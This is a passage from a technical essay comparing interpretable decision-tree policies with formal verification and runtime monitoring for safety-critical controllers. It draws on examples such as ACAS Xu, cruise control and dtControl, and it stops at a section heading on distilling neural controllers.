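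One argument for interpretable policies concerns responsibility. If a controller injures someone, we have to trace the harmful action back to a decision to hold anyone responsible, and an interpretable policy shows which rule produced the action. Paleja and colleagues similarly warn that inaccurate explanations leave predictive models without accountability.

An interpretable policy can show which rule caused an accident, however, without showing who is responsible for that rule. Suppose a car brakes too late because its decision tree has a threshold of 12 metres where 15 would have been safe. An investigator can find the threshold in the tree, but an algorithm chose it. To identify a responsible person, the investigator needs to know who selected the training data, who defined the reward and who approved the result. Those records can also exist for a neural network. The tree's advantage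 here is that a court or an injured person can follow the last step, from the threshold to the late braking, without hiring an expert.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin makes the best-known case for interpretable models. She objects to keeping an opaque model and adding a second model to explain it. She argues that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when.

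An explanation model that matches every output of the original model can still misrepresent how the original works. For example, a model might predict re-arrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in American data. An explanation model could reproduce those predictions with a rule about race that the original never uses. Other explanations leave out too much. In one of Rudin's examples, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for the same picture of a dog. A separate explanation model also gives engineers a second model to troubleshoot if something goes wrong.

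Rudin argues that interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes, at least for structured data with meaningful features. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. She limits her case to high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting. She concedes that some application might require a black box, but says she has not encountered one.

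Her examples mostly concern single decisions about people or equipment, with time to deliberate. A car's controller may act ten times a second, and a surrogate tree with 90% fidelity would then disagree with it once a second on average. Many disagreements would be harmless, but each action affects the next state, so the position the surrogate predicts for the car may soon differ from its actual one. The objection to unfaithful explanations is therefore stronger for feedback loops.

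However, an exact copy of a network doesn't always make it interpretable, as Rudin's reasoning would imply. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts a network into a decision tree that chooses the same action for every input. Each test in this tree weighs all the inputs together, and the tree grows with the width of the network, so few people could read the tree for a large network. Chang and colleagues intend the tree for proofs rather than for readers, and they keep the network as the controller. The proofs ran up to 21 times faster on a toy problem about a car in a valley and twice as fast on one about balancing a pole.

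The claim about accuracy holds up fairly well for controllers whose inputs are speeds and distances. Paleja and colleagues compared their trees with neural networks on six simulated tasks, four of them driving tasks, and report that the trees matched or beat the networks, by up to 33%. That figure corresponds to the lead over the average of three network sizes on a multi-lane road, and the lead over the best of the three is only about 3%. Still, the best tree on that task had 16 leaves and 269 parameters, while the best network had 3,266 parameters. If the input is a camera image, placing a tree after an image-recognition network makes only the tree's part of the system readable.

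Rudin's argument about outside knowledge carries over least to control. A judge can weigh a risk score against the facts of a crime, but nobody can do that for each command in a fast control loop. Engineers also have an option that courts lack, because equations describe how a car moves but not how a released prisoner will behave. They can specify which states count as a crash and try to prove that the controller never lets the car reach them.

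### How to prove something about a network

A verification program for neural networks takes a region of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. It tries either to prove that the property holds for every input in the region or to find a counterexample, an input for which the property fails. It may run out of time before doing either.

Most of the work consists of calculating bounds. A typical neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For example, a braking controller with one neuron might receive the gap d to the car in front, in metres, and output the brake command max(0, 12 − d). We want to prove that the command is at least 3 whenever the gap is between 4 and 8 metres.

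1. The sum 12 − d shrinks as the gap grows, so its extremes are at the ends of the region: 8 for a gap of 4 metres, and 4 for a gap of 8.
2. Both numbers are positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and the brake command lies between 4 and 8.
3. The lower bound of 4 is above 3, which proves the property for every gap in the region, including all those that no test would have tried.

With more neurons, simple bounds become too loose. Suppose a second neuron controls the throttle with max(0, d − 12), and we want to prove that the brake and throttle commands never add up to more than 8 for gaps between 4 and 16 metres. The brake command can reach 8 and the throttle command 4, so adding their separate maximums gives an upper bound of 12, which is too high to prove this. The bound is loose because it doesn't account for both neurons receiving the same gap.

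Splitting the region at 12 metres solves this. Below 12 metres, the throttle command is 0 and the sum is at most 8. Above 12 metres, the brake command is 0 and the sum is at most 4. The property holds in both halves, so it holds in the whole region. Alternating between splitting and bounding in this way is called branch and bound.

Splitting can produce too many cases to check, because n ReLU neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of positive and zero outputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper's algorithm, also called Reluplex, splits only when necessary, which avoids many splits. Newer programs also replace fixed limits with sloped lines, which preserve some of the connection between neurons, and they process many regions at once on graphics processors.

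### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system. An early prototype used 45 neural networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Each network takes five numbers about the two aircraft, such as their speeds and courses, and scores five possible advisories, which include "clear of conflict" and turns in either direction.

Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove, for example, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does if that aircraft is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small disturbances to certain inputs do not change the advisory.

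Ten such properties, four of them applied to all 45 networks, make up 186 problems. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 contest, three programs solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample shows that a network breaks the stated property somewhere in the region, but not that two aircraft would collide, because these properties cover single advisories and not what happens afterwards.

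The same contest shows how far the tools reach beyond ACAS Xu.

| Problem set | Size of the networks | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 solved |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 proved |
| Image classifiers chosen for difficulty | six convolutional networks | 38 of 60 solved |
| Whole main track | from about 100 parameters to 138 million | 3,164 of 3,373 solved |

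A proof about a network with more parameters doesn't necessarily cover more. A proof about the large image classifier covers changes to the pixels of one picture, whereas an ACAS Xu proof can cover a wide range of flight situations. The field is also growing. Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven verification programs in 2025, and Ladner and colleagues ranked thirteen a year later.

The verification programs contain errors. In 2026, eight of the thirteen returned at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result and another leading program had 94. The runner-up, which an AI coding assistant wrote in two months, had none. Rounding is also a problem, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network calculates with limited precision. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming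 Language Challenge* (2025) says that research on formally proving such methods correct has developed separately from the tools in general use.

The organisers want programs to eventually output a proof for each property they report as true. A separate, simpler program could then check the proof, which would fit EASA's suggestion that a tool may not need its own approval if its output is independently verified.

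### From one decision to the whole loop

To show that a controller prevents collisions, the proof has to include the machine it controls. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats these proofs as a separate problem, in which the specification concerns the states of the machine. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the machine's motion as

x′ = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

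where x is the current state, x′ the next one, F(x) the machine's own motion, u(x) the controller's command, B the effect of the command on the state, ε a disturbance and δ the time step. The program begins with a set of starting states, calculates a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats this until a fixed number of steps is complete. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe states, no modelled journey from those starting states is unsafe at any of the calculated steps. This is called reachability analysis.

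Suppose a car approaches a stopped lorry, and its controller sets the speed, in metres per second, to half the gap in metres. The gap starts between 8 and 10 metres, so the speed starts between 4 and 5 metres per second. The time step is one second. If a verification program subtracts these bounds separately, it gets a next gap between 8 − 5 = 3 and 10 − 4 = 6 metres. After one more step, it gets a gap between 0 and 4.5 metres, so it can't rule out a crash. Each step actually halves the gap, which is between 2 and 2.5 metres after two steps. The program's bounds are too wide because it combines the highest speed with the shortest gap, although they never occur together.

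Akinwande and colleagues reduce this error by analyzing the controller and the motion together, and by splitting the sets of states where the bounds are too loose. They tested their program on 12 problems from a 2025 contest. It solved ten, including an adaptive cruise control problem with six state variables over 50 steps, which took half a second. In four of the ten, the required property was false, so the program calculated the reachable states but did not prove safety. Neither their program nor any of the five they compared it with solved the other two problems, a quadrotor with twelve state variables and a docking spacecraft.

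These results also concern simplified machines, because the researchers replaced continuous motion with separate time steps. A proof over 50 steps does not cover the 51st. Some researchers avoid that limit with a safety certificate, a function that defines a set of safe states and comes with a proof that the machine never leaves the set once inside. Ladner and colleagues included 12 certificate problems in their contest, for machines with two to six state variables. Three programs solved all 12, and half of the certificates turned out to be invalid.

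### Runtime assurance

Engineers can also leave the learned controller unverified and supervise it with runtime assurance. A monitor checks the machine's state and the proposed command, and hands control to a simpler backup if the machine is about to leave a region known to be safe. The engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the backup.

For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stopped lorry needs 10 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. If the monitor checks the gap every tenth of a second, the car travels another metre between checks. The monitor must therefore trigger full braking as soon as it measures a gap below 11 metres, or earlier if the brakes respond with a delay or the learned controller might accelerate between checks. This rule is easy to state and check, whatever is inside the learned controller.

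The method depends on having a backup that is safe from every state in which it may take over. Stopping is often a safe backup for a car, but an aircraft in flight can't stop, and an emergency stop on a motorway may cause a collision from behind. The monitor's assumptions must also hold. On a wet road that halves the braking power, the same car needs 20 metres, and a monitor designed for dry roads would intervene too late. If the monitor uses the same faulty sensor as the controller, both may miss the lorry. Engineers can add safety margins, but large margins trigger the backup so often that the learned controller loses much of its value.

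Runtime assurance also shifts the demand for readability from the policy to the monitor. The safety case depends on the monitor, so people most need to understand it, and it is often small enough to read. A decision tree therefore suits the monitor better than it suits the full driving policy.

### What a proof leaves out

Defenders of interpretable policies reply that a proof covers only the properties someone thought to state. For example, researchers have studied the ACAS Xu networks since 2017, but in 2026 the contest added 50 new problems about monotonicity, which usually requires an output to keep moving in one direction as an input increases. Four programs found counterexamples to all 50, and the earlier proofs had not examined this type of behaviour. It is unclear whether the violations would matter in flight, because Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of the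 problem set.

A proof can also be valid for a model that does not match the real system. If the equations assume dry roads, exact sensors or a pilot who always responds in five seconds, the proof does not apply when that assumption is false.

Reading a policy could reveal a property that nobody has stated. In the car-following tree from Ashok and colleagues, one path ends in a decision without testing the distance. An engineer who notices this may ask whether distance should matter there, write the answer down as a property, and have a program check it in every state. Reading a neural network would not prompt a comparable question. However, some omissions are visible without reading the policy. Anyone with the list of inputs can see that a controller, whether a tree or a network, receives no information about wet roads.

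Reading a decision tree gives limited protection against a wrong model, because the tree uses the same measurements as the proof and an algorithm may have derived its rules from the same equations. An experienced driver might still object to a rule that the equations permit. Counterexamples from verification can also prompt new questions, because each one gives engineers a specific state to investigate.

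For controllers with few inputs and well-understood physics, a proof is better evidence of safety than an engineer's judgment from reading the policy, because the proof covers states the engineer would never consider. Reading the policy helps most before the proof, when engineers decide what to prove, and after a failure, when they work out what the proof omitted. This is a reason to want readable policies, but it does not show that every opaque controller is unsafe.

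### Which premises need evidence

Researchers could test the claim that readers find faults which other methods miss. They could plant known faults in a controller, give one group of engineers a decision tree and another group a test program and a verifier, allow both the same time, and count the faults each group finds. The faults should include wrong thresholds and missing conditions as well as obviously absurd actions. To test maintenance, the researchers could ask the engineers to make a specific change, then measure how long it takes and how many new failures it causes.

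The argument that interpretable policies help operators depends on people being able to predict a controller's next action and decide when to take over. Tests of this argument should measure when people intervene as well as what they predict, because someone can predict a controller well and still intervene too late. They should also compare people who see the policy with people who learned the controller's behaviour through practice, without seeing it.

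The arguments about approval and responsibility are only partly empirical. Researchers can measure whether readable policies help authorities reject more unsafe controllers or help investigators find the cause of an accident faster. People would still have to decide on moral and legal grounds whether an injured person is owed an understandable reason, even if giving one prevents no accidents.

The case for verification also rests on assumptions that can be tested. Engineers can record how often a real machine enters states that the calculations ruled out, and how often a monitor intervenes too late. After an accident, investigators can check whether the controller violated a proven property, which would point to a faulty model or verifier, or did something that no stated property prohibited.

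## Turning a computed controller into a tree without losing its guarantees

Engineers can sometimes get a control policy that is both readable and proven to meet its goal. Synthesis programs such as SCOTS and Uppaal Stratego take a model of a machine and a goal, such as keeping a car from hitting the one in front, and compute a controller that provably achieves the goal in the model. The controller is a table of the permitted actions for each state. If another program rewrites this table as a decision tree that permits the same actions in every listed state, everything proved about the table also holds for the tree.

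The program dtControl turns a computed controller into a decision tree while keeping its guarantees. *dtControl* explains that a tree replacing a proven controller has to match it exactly, since a single wrong leaf could invalidate the proof. Ordinary machine learning, by contrast, avoids fitting a tree too closely to its examples because the tree has to work on new data.

The synthesis program divides continuous quantities such as speed and distance into small cells to get a finite table, and it lists only the cells for which it found a permitted action. A tree, however, returns an action for any input, even when a worn brake or a faulty sensor has taken the car into a state that the table does not list, and no proof covers that action. Engineers who discard the table therefore need another way to detect such states.

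### Building the tree test by test

Ashok and colleagues build the tree with a short procedure, which begins with the whole table:

1. If all states in the list permit the same set of actions, create a leaf with that set and stop.
2. Otherwise, try out many predicates and calculate how mixed the two resulting lists would be for each one.
3. Put the predicate that leaves the lists least mixed into the tree, split the list, and apply the procedure to both parts.

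The measure of how mixed the lists are is the impurity. By default, dtControl calculates it from the entropy of each list:

H = −Σ p_B · log₂ p_B

where p_B is the share of states that permit exactly the set of actions B. The entropy is 0 if all states permit the same set, and 1 if two sets are equally common. The impurity of a predicate is the average entropy of the two lists it creates, weighted by their lengths.

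Suppose a car-following table has eight states, one for each combination of a speed v_o of 2 or 4 and a distance d of 5, 10, 15 or 20. The car may only decelerate (dec) at distances 5 and 10, may also stay in neutral (neu) at 15, and may do either or accelerate (acc) at 20. Four states therefore permit {dec}, two permit {dec, neu} and two permit {dec, neu, acc}, so the entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5. Four single-variable tests are possible.

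| Test | Entropy if the answer is yes | Entropy if the answer is no | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_o ≤ 2 | 1.5 (4 states) | 1.5 (4 states) | 1.5 |
| d ≤ 5 | 0 (2 states) | 1.58 (6 states) | 1.19 |
| d ≤ 10 | 0 (4 states) | 1 (4 states) | 0.5 |
| d ≤ 15 | 0.92 (6 states) | 0 (2 states) | 0.69 |

The program chooses d ≤ 10, because ½·0 + ½·1 = 0.5 is the lowest value. The yes-list becomes a leaf with {dec}. In the no-list, the test d ≤ 15 separates the two remaining sets completely, so the finished tree has two tests and three leaves. Speed does not appear in the tree because it makes no difference in this table.

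The choice of measure has a large effect on tree size for real controllers. For a cruise-control problem with about 300,000 states, Ashok and colleagues got a tree with 987 nodes using entropy and one with 89,503 nodes using a cruder measure, which counts only the states that differ from the majority in the worse of the two lists.

Even with a good measure, the procedure looks only one test ahead, so it can miss a test that seems second best now but leads to a smaller tree later. Finding the smallest tree is NP-complete. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) reports that dtPaynt, a program that searches systematically for trees of the smallest possible depth, solved only 15 of 38 test problems when given 20 minutes for each. A large tree from dtControl therefore does not prove that a controller is complicated, because a much smaller tree may exist.

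### From single variables to equations

The size of the tree also depends on which predicates the program may try. The simplest kind, called axis-aligned, compares one variable with a constant, as in d ≤ 10. These predicates are easy to read, and the program can try them all because a finite table allows only a limited number. But they describe some relationships badly. If a car may accelerate whenever the distance is more than three times its speed, the tree has to approximate this slanted boundary with many small steps.

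A linear predicate compares a weighted sum of several variables with a constant, so it could express that rule as 3·v_o − d < 0. Since the weights can take infinitely many values, the program has to use heuristics to find promising ones. The benefit varies with the problem and the method. *dtControl* reports that linear predicates cut the tree from 8,649 leaves to 67 in a model of a building with ten rooms. On the cruise-control problem, the best linear method reduced 494 leaves to 374, while another increased them to 543. The weights are also often hard to interpret, because half the speed plus a fifth of the distance rarely corresponds to anything an engineer would recognise.

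Algebraic predicates can contain any mathematical function of the variables, including squares and logarithms. There are too many such functions to try them all, so dtControl 2.0 relies on templates that the user writes from knowledge of the machine. For example, an engineer can suggest the form d + (v_o − v_f)·c₀ > c₁, where v_f is the front car's speed, and the program then finds suitable constants.

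The user can also set how strongly the program favours readable tests. The program divides each predicate's impurity by a priority between 0 and 1. If linear predicates have a priority of ½, the program chooses one only if its impurity is at most half that of the best axis-aligned test. Engineers can also pick each predicate themselves, which may produce a larger tree that they understand better. The tree remains exact whichever predicates they choose, because the procedure continues until every leaf is correct.

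### Giving up permitted actions

Determinization can make the tree far smaller. In this mode, dtControl stops splitting a list of states once they all share at least one action, and creates a leaf with that action.

The controller still meets a safety goal, such as never crashing, after this change. In a safe controller, every permitted action leads from a safe state to another safe state, so the machine stays safe no matter which permitted actions the tree selects or how often.

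The same reasoning fails if the machine has to reach a goal. Suppose a robot must leave a building with two adjoining rooms, where the left room has an exit on its left side and the right room has one on its right side. A table could permit both directions in both rooms, because a robot that moves to the other room can still leave through the exit there. If determinization keeps only "right" in the left room and only "left" in the right room, the robot goes back and forth forever. Kinská and colleagues discuss an abstract version of this problem and avoid it by permitting only actions that have some chance of bringing the machine closer to its goal.

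The size of the tree also depends on when the program chooses among the permitted actions. If it picks one at random for each state before building the tree, it destroys regularities that the tree could use. On the cruise-control problem, this produced 382,737 nodes, more than the table has lines. *dtControl* introduced a method that chooses during construction instead. At each node, the program counts how often each action occurs in the current list and assigns each state whichever of its permitted actions is most frequent. This produced 3 nodes on the same problem. Ashok and colleagues later refined the method so that the choice also depends on the predicate under consideration, which reduced the tree for a helicopter model from 221 nodes to 123.

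The sizes below come from the experiments in *dtControl* and those by Ashok and colleagues. The exact trees use axis-aligned predicates and keep all permitted actions.

| Controller | States in the table | Nodes in the exact tree | Nodes after determinization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating for ten rooms | 26,244 | 17,297 | 7 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 987 | 3 |
| Helicopter | 280,539 | 6,347 | 123 |
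| Road traffic | 16,639,662 | 12,573 | 97 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 338,389 | 31,499 |
| Aircraft | 2,135,056 | 913,857 | already one action per state |

The truck and aircraft examples show that determinization does not make every controller readable. The program cannot determinize the aircraft controller because its table already has only one action per state.

In the heating example, the seven-node tree describes two ordinary thermostats. One heater runs if the second room is at 20.625 degrees or below, and the other follows the same rule for the fifth room. *dtControl* concludes that the building needs temperature sensors in only two of its ten rooms. Hardly anyone would have noticed this by reading 26,244 lines. However, an operator who removes the other eight sensors can no longer tell whether those rooms have left the range of temperatures for which the proof holds.

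### The cruise-control case

In the cruise-control problem, a controller must keep a car from hitting the one in front and, as a secondary goal, keep the distance between them small. In each time step, each car can accelerate by 2, hold its speed or decelerate by 2, and speeds range from −6 (reversing) to 14. Uppaal Stratego computed a safe controller, and researchers have since stored it in several forms.

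| Form | Size | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | about 300,000 lines, 418 MB | Nobody can survey it |
| Binary decision diagram | 1,448 nodes | It tests single bits instead of speeds and distances |
| Exact tree with axis-aligned predicates | 987 nodes | It is still too large to explain |
| Determinized tree | 3 nodes | The car only slows down |
| Exact tree with algebraic predicates | 11 nodes | An expert has to supply the predicates |

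Some published tree sizes for this problem count every node, and others count only the tests. A binary tree has one more leaf than it has tests, so a tree with 987 nodes has 493 tests and 494 leaves. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) reports only the tests, 493, for a tree of the same size. The figures for the binary decision diagram do differ, because its size depends on the order of the bits and on how the program encodes the actions. *dtControl* gives 1,815 nodes and Chakraborty and colleagues give 2,115. Ashok and colleagues list their 1,448 among determinized diagrams, so that figure may not describe the full controller.

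The three-node tree has one test and two leaves, and it makes the car decelerate until it reaches its minimum speed. In this model the minimum is −6, so the car ends up reversing away from the traffic ahead. It never hits the car in front, and the safety proof still holds, but the behavior is impractical. Determinization preserved the proven safety property but discarded the secondary goal because the program had no information about it.

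To get a small tree that keeps all permitted actions, Ashok and colleagues used the equation for the distance after t seconds:

d_new = d + (v_f − v_o)·t + ½·(a_f − a_o)·t²

where a_f and a_o are the accelerations of the front car and our car. In the worst case, the front car decelerates as hard as it can until it reaches its minimum speed. Accelerating now is safe if our car can accelerate for one time step, then decelerate continuously, and still keep the required distance.

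Suppose both cars drive at speed 10, the gap is 30, the required distance is 5 and a time step lasts one second.

1. If our car accelerates first, it travels 11 units in the first second and reaches speed 12. It then decelerates to −6, which takes nine seconds and carries it another 27 units, so it travels 38 in total. The front car advances 16 units in eight seconds while it decelerates to −6, then reverses 12 units in the remaining two seconds, a total of 4. The gap shrinks by 34 units, so the cars collide.
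2. If our car stays in neutral first, it travels 10 units in the first second and 16 in the eight seconds after that, a total of 26. In the same nine seconds, the front car moves forward 16 and back 6, a total of 10. The gap shrinks by 16 to 14, which is more than the required 5.
3. The controller may therefore decelerate or stay in neutral here, but not accelerate.

The 11-node tree has five tests. The root performs the first check, and the next test performs the second. The other three deal with cars already at their minimum or maximum speed. The tree permits exactly the same actions as the 300,000-line table.

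Unlike a tree with bare thresholds, this one shows an engineer why accelerating is forbidden, and a reviewer could trace its two main predicates to the requirement to keep a minimum distance. But each predicate is a long formula that few people could evaluate in their head. Kinská and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensibility depends on how complex the predicates are as well as on the number of nodes.

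The computed table provides an independent check, even if an engineer who can derive these predicates could have written the controller by hand. If the engineer had forgotten that the front car can reverse, the tree would have needed extra nodes to match the table, and those nodes would have pointed to the error.

Ashok and colleagues found the bug in this model by reading a tree. According to *dtControl*, a reader immediately notices that the car slows down when the car in front is far away, which led the researchers to discover that the model did not describe the behaviour they intended. A safety proof could not have revealed this, because slowing down behind a distant car is safe.

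The 2020 paper attributes the discovery to a tree with very few nodes, but the 2021 paper attributes it to the 11-node tree. A determinized tree may slow the car down only because the program discarded the other permitted actions, so that behaviour alone is poor evidence of a faulty model. The 11-node tree keeps every permitted action, so if it forbids accelerating behind a distant car, the synthesis program must have found accelerating unsafe in the model, and the engineer has good reason to ask why. Engineers who use small trees to look for bugs should therefore check any odd behaviour against the full set of permitted actions.

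### Shared branches, memory and shields

A tree often contains the same group of tests in several places. Chakraborty and colleagues merge these duplicates to produce a predicate decision diagram, in which several branches can lead to the same node. They use merging methods from binary decision diagrams but keep readable tests such as d ≤ 10.

Merging works best if the tests occur in the same order on every path, so the program first imposes one order on the whole diagram. This usually makes the diagram larger and can create impossible branches, such as one that requires the temperature to be both below 19 and above 20. The program then searches for a better order, removes the impossible branches, and simplifies the diagram further by ignoring states that the original table does not list.

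For the ten-room heating controller, the number of tests falls from 8,648 to 344 with no loss of permitted actions. For the cruise controller, it falls only from 493 to 476. Across the 25 controllers compared, the diagram has fewer tests than the tree in eight cases, the same number in eight and more in nine. The largest controller is pnueli-zuck, a protocol in which several processes compete for a shared resource. Its tree has 85,685 tests. Imposing a fixed order increased this to about 1.3 million, and the later steps reduced it to 72,192, which is still far too many to read.

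Chakraborty and colleagues argue that merging also makes a diagram easier to understand, much as avoiding duplicate code does for a program. That may be true of the diagram as a whole, but merging could make a single decision harder to understand, because someone who looks at a shared node cannot tell which facts led there without tracing the route back. Settling this would require experiments with readers.

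Another extension deals with controllers that need memory. So far, the state has contained everything relevant, but real sensors often leave something out. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs Using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a mouse in a maze that can sense only which directions are open. Several places look identical to it, so it has to remember something about its route. Its controller has two modes. In the first, the mouse goes up to the top corridor and then left until it recognises where it is. It then switches to the second, which takes it to the target.

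Each mode normally has two tables, one for the actions and one for when to change modes. Azeem and colleagues convert all of these tables into trees without changing the controller's behaviour. The trees for the maze never test whether the mouse can go up, so this information is unnecessary. On two sets of test problems, the descriptions of when to change modes shrank by average factors of 13.5 and 5.5, while those of the actions shrank by only about 1.7. Azeem and colleagues use size as a proxy for explainability, but size doesn't reflect the reader's need to know the current mode before any of the trees is informative.

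Trees can also describe a shield, a form of runtime assurance that blocks a learned controller's unsafe actions and lets it choose among the rest. Kinská and colleagues cite Uppaal Coshy (Brorholt and colleagues, 2025), a program that computes compact shields automatically. Determinization is a poor way to shrink a shield because it leaves only one permitted action in each state, so the learned controller has nothing to decide. The relevant size for a shield in the cruise-control case is therefore 987 or 11 nodes rather than 3.

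### Trading a little performance for a much smaller tree

Some controllers have so many special cases that every exact tree is too large to read. The latest program in the family, which Kinská and colleagues presented in July 2026, lets the user give up a small amount of performance. The user chooses a number ε, and the program looks for a small tree T that satisfies

|V_T(s₀) − V(s₀)| ≤ ε

where s₀ is the state in which the machine starts, V(s₀) is the best achievable result from there, and V_T(s₀) is the result with the tree in control. If the goal is to arrive without an accident, V is the probability of doing so, and ε = 0.001 means that the tree may lower this probability by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

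The main example is a robot on a hillside that has to reach a place needing repair without hitting an obstacle. Whatever direction it chooses, it has a 10% chance of sliding south instead. An exact tree for the best controller has 33 nodes. The program first removes states that the robot never reaches under this controller and states where its choice makes no difference, which reduces the tree to 21 nodes without lowering the probability of success. With ε = 0.001, only five nodes remain, and they form a rule that is easy to remember: go up to the top edge, then right to the border, then down.

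Several steps make the tree smaller. The program compares the best result achievable from each state with the worst, to calculate how much the choices in and after that state could matter. If the difference is below ε, it can ignore the state. It may also stop splitting a list of states before they all share the same action, and give the resulting leaf the action best supported among them. Finally, it tries removing branches one at a time. Removing a branch could do more damage than expected, so the program recalculates V_T(s₀) with a model checker, a tool that computes such probabilities from the model, and rejects any tree that exceeds the limit.

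This last check is an important improvement on a 2015 method by Brázdil and colleagues, which simulated the controller many times and ignored states that rarely or never occurred. When Kinská and colleagues rebuilt that method for comparison, some of its trees lost more than ε.

The new program solved 37 of the 38 test problems within the time limit. With ε = 0, it returned trees of at most 15 nodes for 15 problems, and with ε = 0.01 it did so for 30. A single node was enough in 18 cases, including pnueli-zuck, for which the older program had needed 171,373 nodes. The goal in pnueli-zuck was only for a particular process to eventually reach a certain point. Almost any behaviour achieves this, so most of the older program's tree recorded choices that made no difference.

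A single-node tree is less simple than it looks. It names one action, and if that action is unavailable in the current state, the controller picks an available one at random. Some other part of the system must therefore know which actions are available, and the reader of the tree does not see that part. Random choices would also make a safety-critical machine harder to test, because it might behave differently each time in the same situation. (Users can switch off the steps that rely on random choice, at the price of larger trees.)

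The main concern for safety is that the limit ε applies only to the result from the starting state. Suppose a car skids in a particular way on one journey in 2,000, and braking then always causes a crash while steering always avoids one. A tree that brakes in this skid raises the probability of a crash per journey by 0.0005. With ε = 0.001, the program may accept the tree even though it makes the wrong choice every time the skid occurs. A car that makes two journeys a day would crash about once every three years because of this omission.

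Rare states and dangerous states often coincide, because engineers design machines to stay out of danger most of the time. A method that shrinks the tree by leaving out nodes for rare states is therefore most likely to leave out the ones needed in emergencies. A reader cannot tell that anything is missing from the five-node tree, because it looks like a complete description of how to cross the hillside and nothing in it marks the places where it prescribes a bad action.

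Some of the problem remains even when ε is 0. The robot's 33-node tree gives the best action in every state, including those the robot should never enter, but the 21-node tree is only certain to be optimal from the starting state. If someone lifts the robot into the leftmost column, which it never reaches under the best controller, the 21-node tree may send it in a direction that nobody has checked. Similarly, a real car may enter a state that is unreachable in its model, for example after a gust of wind or a sensor fault.

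Engineers can reduce these risks by using only the steps based on how much the choice of action matters in a state, however rarely the machine reaches it. Such a step would keep the skid state, because braking and steering lead to opposite results there. Engineers could also represent the set of safe actions exactly and apply the approximation only to secondary goals such as comfort or fuel consumption. For a car, ε would then limit how much extra fuel the tree may use, and the exact part would still rule out crashes.

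It is also unclear how well the small sizes carry over to physical machines. Many of the 38 problems are communication protocols and puzzles. Kinská and colleagues selected models written in the language of the model checker PRISM, which excludes the cruise-control, helicopter and aircraft controllers from the earlier papers.

### When an exact tree explains little

All these methods start with a finite table or a model from which a program can compute one. A neural network that takes continuous measurements as input has no such table. To make their exact copies of networks, Chang and colleagues instead use the fact that a network with ReLU neurons behaves like a weighted sum of its inputs as long as no neuron switches between zero and a positive output.

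For example, a controller might be a network with one hidden neuron, h = max(0, 12 − d), where d is the distance to the car in front. The network brakes if h is greater than 3 and coasts otherwise. The converted tree first tests whether 12 − d is positive. If not, h is 0 and the tree coasts. If so, h equals 12 − d, and a second test checks whether this exceeds 3, that is, whether d is below 9. The tree has two tests and three leaves, and it agrees with the network at every distance.

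For a larger network, the procedure adds such a test for each neuron whose sign is still undecided and then compares the scores of the possible actions. It leaves out branches that no input can reach. Chang and colleagues prove that the number of nodes grows polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer, while the worst-case size in some earlier methods grew exponentially. They call the result a soft decision tree, although each test has a definite yes or no answer. The tree matches the network exactly, but it isn't readable because its tests are still the neurons' weighted sums.

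Even a small, readable tree can mislead readers about the reason for a decision. Suppose a monitor brakes if the gap is at most 10 metres or if the front car is braking. Its tree first tests the gap and, if the gap is larger than 10, tests whether the front car is braking. If the front car brakes 50 metres ahead, the path through the tree is "gap above 10, front car braking, therefore brake". An accident investigator might conclude that the large gap was part of the reason, but the monitor would have braked at any distance. Reversing the order of the tests moves the redundant test to the path where the front car isn't braking and the gap is at most 10.

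Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that for some functions, every decision tree has paths with far more tests than the decision requires. A program can quickly remove the redundant tests from a path. It ignores one test at a time and drops that test if every leaf that can then be reached prescribes the same action. In the example, this leaves "front car braking, therefore brake".

In a 2020 paper on interpretability and computational complexity, Barceló and colleagues compared how hard such questions are for different kinds of models. For a decision tree, a program can efficiently check whether a given set of facts is enough to determine the decision. For a neural network with several layers, the same check is coNP-complete, about as hard as the verification problems that Reluplex solves. Finding the smallest sufficient set of facts is already NP-complete for a tree, and harder still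 for a network. These results describe worst-case computation and don't measure how well people understand the answer. Still, they give trees an advantage even when nobody reads the whole tree, because a program can extract a correct and concise reason for a single decision from a tree with thousands of nodes.

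## Distilling a neural controller into a tree

An exact copy of a neural network is rarely readable, so engineers who want a small tree usually approximate the network instead. They run the network in a simulator, record the action it takes in each state, and train a tree on the recordings. None of the network's guarantees carry over to the tree, so the engineers have to test or verify it from the beginning.

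### Why copying the network's own runs fails

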